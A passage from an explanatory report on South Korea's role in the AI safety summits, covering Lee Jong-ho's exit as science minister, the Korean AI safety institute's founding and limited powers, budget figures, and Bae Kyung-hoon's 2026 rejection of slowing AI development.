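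Britain's change of government in July 2024 is the weakest of these explanations. It removed Rishi Sunak, who founded the summit series, but Labour's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic". The government's stated reason for not signing the Paris text was that it did too little on security. Campos and Touzet read the refusal to sign as a possible defence of Bletchley's legacy. UKAI, a British trade body, welcomed the refusal partly because it kept open the chance to work closely with American partners.

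### New Delhi

Caroli reported after Paris that some European officials were considering asking for an end to the summits. India still held the next one, in February 2026, and mostly followed France's direction. The AI Impact Summit was organised around people, planet and progress, and one of its seven working groups covered safe and trusted AI. More than 300 exhibitors took part in its trade fair. According to Digital Watch's *Keynote-HE Emmanuel Macron*, Macron told the meeting that the previous summit had been called "action" and this one "impact", but that "the real name is simpler: AI together".

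## What did Korea, and Lee himself, do after he left the ministry?

Lee had been out of office for almost six months when the Paris summit opened. On 18 July 2024, President Yoon nominated Yoo Sang-im to succeed him, but Lee remained minister until Yoo took over on 16 August. Yoon handed Yoo the letter of appointment three days later, according to Asia Business Daily's *President Yoon Presents Appointment Letter to Science and ICT Minister Yoo Sang-im*.

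In Daum's *Yoon names SNU prof. as new science minister* (2024), Yoon's chief of staff said Yoo, a materials scientist who was also a professor at Seoul National University, was the right person to overhaul science policy, including how the government divides up research money. The article gives no reason for Lee's departure. The government had cut the 2024 research budget to 26.5 trillion won (about $19 billion), which angered scientists, and Lee may have lost his job over the dispute. But he had served for more than two years, since Yoon's first day in office, so it may have been an ordinary reshuffle. Nothing suggests that the AI summits played a part, and Yoo indicated that AI would remain a priority.

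### The safety institute

The Korean AI safety institute is the easiest of Lee's promises to check, though after Bletchley he had promised only to study the idea. Yoon committed Korea to creating the institute in his opening remarks to the leaders on 21 May 2024. An official in Yoon's office told Asia Business Daily (*Korea to Launch AI Safety Research Institute Within the Year*) that the government was still discussing where and how to set it up.

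The next day, at the press briefing after the ministers' session, Lee announced that the institute would open at the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI). "We cannot ignore our anxiety over associated risks to our society," he said, according to Daum's *Korea to establish AI safety institute at ETRI* (2024). The institute was therefore the president's policy, and Lee announced its location.

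The government kept the promise after Lee left. In October it decided to open the AI safety institute in November, within ETRI but with an office in Pangyo, just south of Seoul, as Asia Business Daily's *Government to Open AI Safety Research Institute in November* reported. The institute opened on 27 November 2024 with Kim Myuhng-joo, a professor of information security at Seoul Women's University, as its first director. MSIT described it as a follow-up to the Seoul summit, according to The Korea Times' *Korea's AI safety institute officially launches* (2024).

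At the institute's opening, Kim said it would help Korean companies reduce risks that could hold back their competitiveness, "rather than working as a regulatory body". The previous week, he had discussed with European officials how Korean firms entering the European market could get regulatory exemptions. Britain's institute was not a regulator either, but Kim went further by citing exports as a reason for safety work. His position was close to Lee's call at Bletchley for safety within limits.

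The institute started with eight people on loan from ETRI and planned to have 18 by January and eventually about 30, while the British institute had about 130. Asia Business Daily's *Kim Myung-joo, Inaugural Director, "Active International Cooperation"* linked the staff shortage to the institute's placement within ETRI, which Lee had announced.

Lee had also promised closer cooperation among safety institutes. Their international network held its first meeting in San Francisco on 20 November 2024, a week before the Korean institute opened. Its ten members were South Korea, the United States, Britain, Japan, Singapore, Canada, Australia, Kenya, France and the EU. They worked on AI-generated content, testing methods, and the risks of advanced systems. The United States became chair, and Kim expected the members to choose a vice-chair in Paris. They evidently did not, since the network's leadership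 was still undecided in July, five months after the summit, according to a presentation by the Korea AI Safety Institute.

### What the institute can and cannot do

By October 2026 the institute was testing new Korean and foreign models for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity, national security and autonomous action, according to Jung Hyun-jung's *AI Gets a "Stress Test" Too* (2026). These areas overlap with the severe risks that ministers had named in Seoul.

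Kim described the rest of the institute's work in *AI Risk Is Only Beginning* (2026), an interview with Kim Dong-won published shortly before the institute's second anniversary. It had assessed models in a government programme to develop Korean foundation models, the large general-purpose systems that developers build other products on. It had also helped check AI systems before the internet company Kakao and the National Assembly deployed them, and had studied the safety of AI agents with a Singaporean institute. The same model can get different safety results in Korean and English, so Korea cannot rely entirely on foreign tests.

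Kim was most concerned about agents, which carry out tasks instead of only answering questions. An agent that deletes files or spends money can harm people who never used it. Kim wanted humans to approve actions that are hard to reverse, a second AI system to monitor the agent, and logs to let investigators trace the cause of an accident.

The main unsolved problem was that the institute wanted to test models before release, but developers did not have to give it access. "Companies don't tell us to come and evaluate just because we want to," Kim said. The institute had signed an agreement with OpenAI in June 2026, OpenAI's fourth with a national safety institute. Park Jong-jin (2026), in *OpenAI Extends Cooperation with Korea from Security to Safety*, reports that the two would share evaluation methods and benchmarks and exchange technical information for tests suited to the Korean language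 and society. Kim was still asking for access five months later, so the agreement cannot have solved the problem.

The institute supplies evidence, and the company and the government decide what to do with it. It also cannot approve or stop a release. This role is very different from the presumption of danger that some participants had suggested at Bletchley.

Korea's AI Basic Act, which came into force early in 2026, had changed little for the most powerful models by that summer. It places extra duties on developers of models trained with at least 10²⁶ calculations. According to Park, no model had to meet those duties in June 2026, and officials would need developers' help to find out how much computing a model had used. This threshold differs in kind from the one ministers discussed in Seoul because it is based on the computing used to train a model, which is easier to define than the model's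 abilities but only a rough guide to its danger.

The ministry's budget also increasingly favors AI promotion over safety. *AI Breaches and Hacking Continue* (Park, 2026) reports figures that Lee Ju-hee, a Democratic Party lawmaker, obtained from MSIT. The ministry's 2027 budget plan allocates 6.149 trillion won to AI performance and infrastructure and 27.4 billion won to safety and trust, a ratio of 224 to 1. Some of that gap is unavoidable because computing equipment costs far more than testers, and one server-purchasing project accounts for 3.85 trillion won. The increase in the ratio is harder to excuse. It was 36 to 1 in 2024, Lee Jong-ho's last year as minister and the first year with any money classed as safety spending. The 2027 plan increases safety spending by 36 percent and spending on performance and infrastructure by 116 percent.

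### Yoo in Paris

Yoo led Korea's delegation to the Paris summit. On 10 February 2025, at a session on the competitiveness and sustainability of AI, he said that the world's AI systems already used about as much electricity as a country, and cited studies suggesting that this could increase tenfold. He treated this as a technical problem and gave the same answer as Lee, that Korea would develop low-power, high-performance AI chips.

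He also presented the AI Basic Act, a planned national computing centre and Korea's AI education programmes. He discussed technical cooperation in meetings with the White House's Lynne Parker, an EU vice-president and Singapore's digital minister. Some of these talks covered joint development and mutual recognition of standards.

Korea signed the Paris statement. Asia Business Daily told Korean readers that the statement contained concrete plans based on Seoul's three goals. None of the newspaper's examples is a safety measure, so the claim of continuity with Seoul is only partly convincing.

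Yoo's remarks were narrower than Lee's had been. Lim reported that Lee, welcoming the ministers in Seoul, asked what governments should do to withstand AI's harmful effects and how to make its development sustainable. In the newspaper's account of Paris, Yoo discussed sustainability but not severe risks or the unfinished work on thresholds, though he may have raised those in private.

Ko Hak-soo, who headed Korea's privacy regulator, also said attention had moved from "mostly unconfirmed risks or extreme scenarios" to innovation, according to *Focus of AI discussion shifting away from extreme-risk warnings* (Yoo, 2025). His wording suggests some sympathy with the change, but he ran a separate agency and was not speaking for MSIT.

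Korea's delegation was junior to several others. Knott's *What happened at the Paris AI Summit* lists India's and Canada's prime ministers, the American vice-president and a Chinese vice-premier among the attendees. Korea was in a political crisis at the time. Yoon had declared martial law on 3 December 2024, and the National Assembly had impeached him eleven days later. By February his powers were suspended and the finance minister, Choi Sang-mok, was acting president.

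Yoon, who had hosted the Seoul leaders' session, could not go to Paris because the crisis had left him suspended from the presidency. He might not have gone anyway, since it was normal for Korea to send a minister. Lee had represented Korea in person at Bletchley, which Yoon joined by video, and Korea again sent its science minister to New Delhi a year after Paris, when the crisis was over.

### Bae and the argument about slowing down

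Bae Kyung-hoon succeeded Yoo in July 2025, under the government elected after Yoon's removal, and also became a deputy prime minister. He was to lead the delegation to the New Delhi summit in February 2026. Before the visit, he said Korea would seek to lead in global AI governance, "building on the past Seoul summit" and an AI initiative in APEC, the forum of Asia-Pacific economies (The Korea Times, 2026).

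Bae planned to present Korea's experience with AI in healthcare, manufacturing and education, along with its chip industry and the Basic Act. He was also due to co-chair, with Singapore, a ministerial meeting of the Global Partnership on AI, an international policy forum. He wanted more contact with developing countries and access to AI's benefits for everyone in society. These plans developed the innovation and inclusion parts of Seoul's agenda, but the preview includes little of the safety part beyond a general call for responsible use.

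Bae had to discuss safety more directly that September. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for slower development of frontier AI so that safety measures could catch up. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis also supported slowing down. Four days later, Bae replied in a social media post, which Ahn Se-jun (2026) reported in *What AI Needs Is Not "Speed Control" but "Speed Responsibility"*.

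"We cannot afford to slow AI down now," Bae wrote. He argued that a country already in the lead could adjust its speed, but one still catching up was in a completely different position. Falling further behind would affect its economy and security as well as its technology. He said safety technology and rules had to move faster too, and that Korea needed both an accelerator for research and industry and working brakes for the risks.

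Like Bae, Korea's National AI Strategy Committee rejected a slowdown on 1 October, and it proposed that Korea build its own frontier models while improving verification and control even faster, according to Park (2026), in *National AI Strategy Committee: "No Slowing of AI"*. Anadolu Agency's *South Korean Science Minister Bae* (2026) notes that President Trump also opposed a slowdown, arguing that it would help China.

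Bae's argument has some merit. If the most dangerous models are being built elsewhere, a Korean pause would hurt Korea a good deal and reduce the world's risk only slightly. But every country behind the leaders can make the same argument, and the leaders can then point to those countries as a reason not to slow down themselves.

In November 2023 Lee had left open what should happen if safety and speed conflicted. Bae came closer to an answer, at least for the country as a whole, which would keep going. He said Korea did not have to choose between the two, but this avoids the hard case, in which a particular model needs months more work before it is safe to release. The brakes he wanted would have to work in that case, and the institute Korea founded after the Seoul summit has no authority to apply them.

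### Lee back at the university

Lee returned to Seoul National University. The public statements found from the months after he left office are about semiconductors. On 14 October 2024 he joined a panel of former ministers on Korea's chip industry, which Asia Business Daily covered in *Hankyung Association Holds Special Talk with Former Ministers*. He said Samsung had done well but had not responded adequately to recent changes, and that no company could now handle every technology alone. He urged closer cooperation with universities and research institutes.

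Three days later, he repeated the point in an interview at his laboratory, which Asia Business Daily published as *Samsung, Closed Attitude and Excessive Pride Hinder Innovation*. He said Samsung was so concerned with secrecy that its own departments had trouble communicating. He compared it unfavourably with the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, which had once sent dozens of engineers to help Apple with a defect that was Apple's own fault. He discussed AI only as a business opportunity, which had made Nvidia rich and which he thought would benefit Samsung next.

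He also recalled that as minister he had often said, "We can be wrong." He meant it as advice to senior managers, who he thought should listen more to their staff.

Both appearances took place nearly four months before the Paris summit, so Lee could not have assessed it in either. Searches in Korean found no later comments by him on the summit, and none on AI safety since he left the ministry, though they may have missed some.
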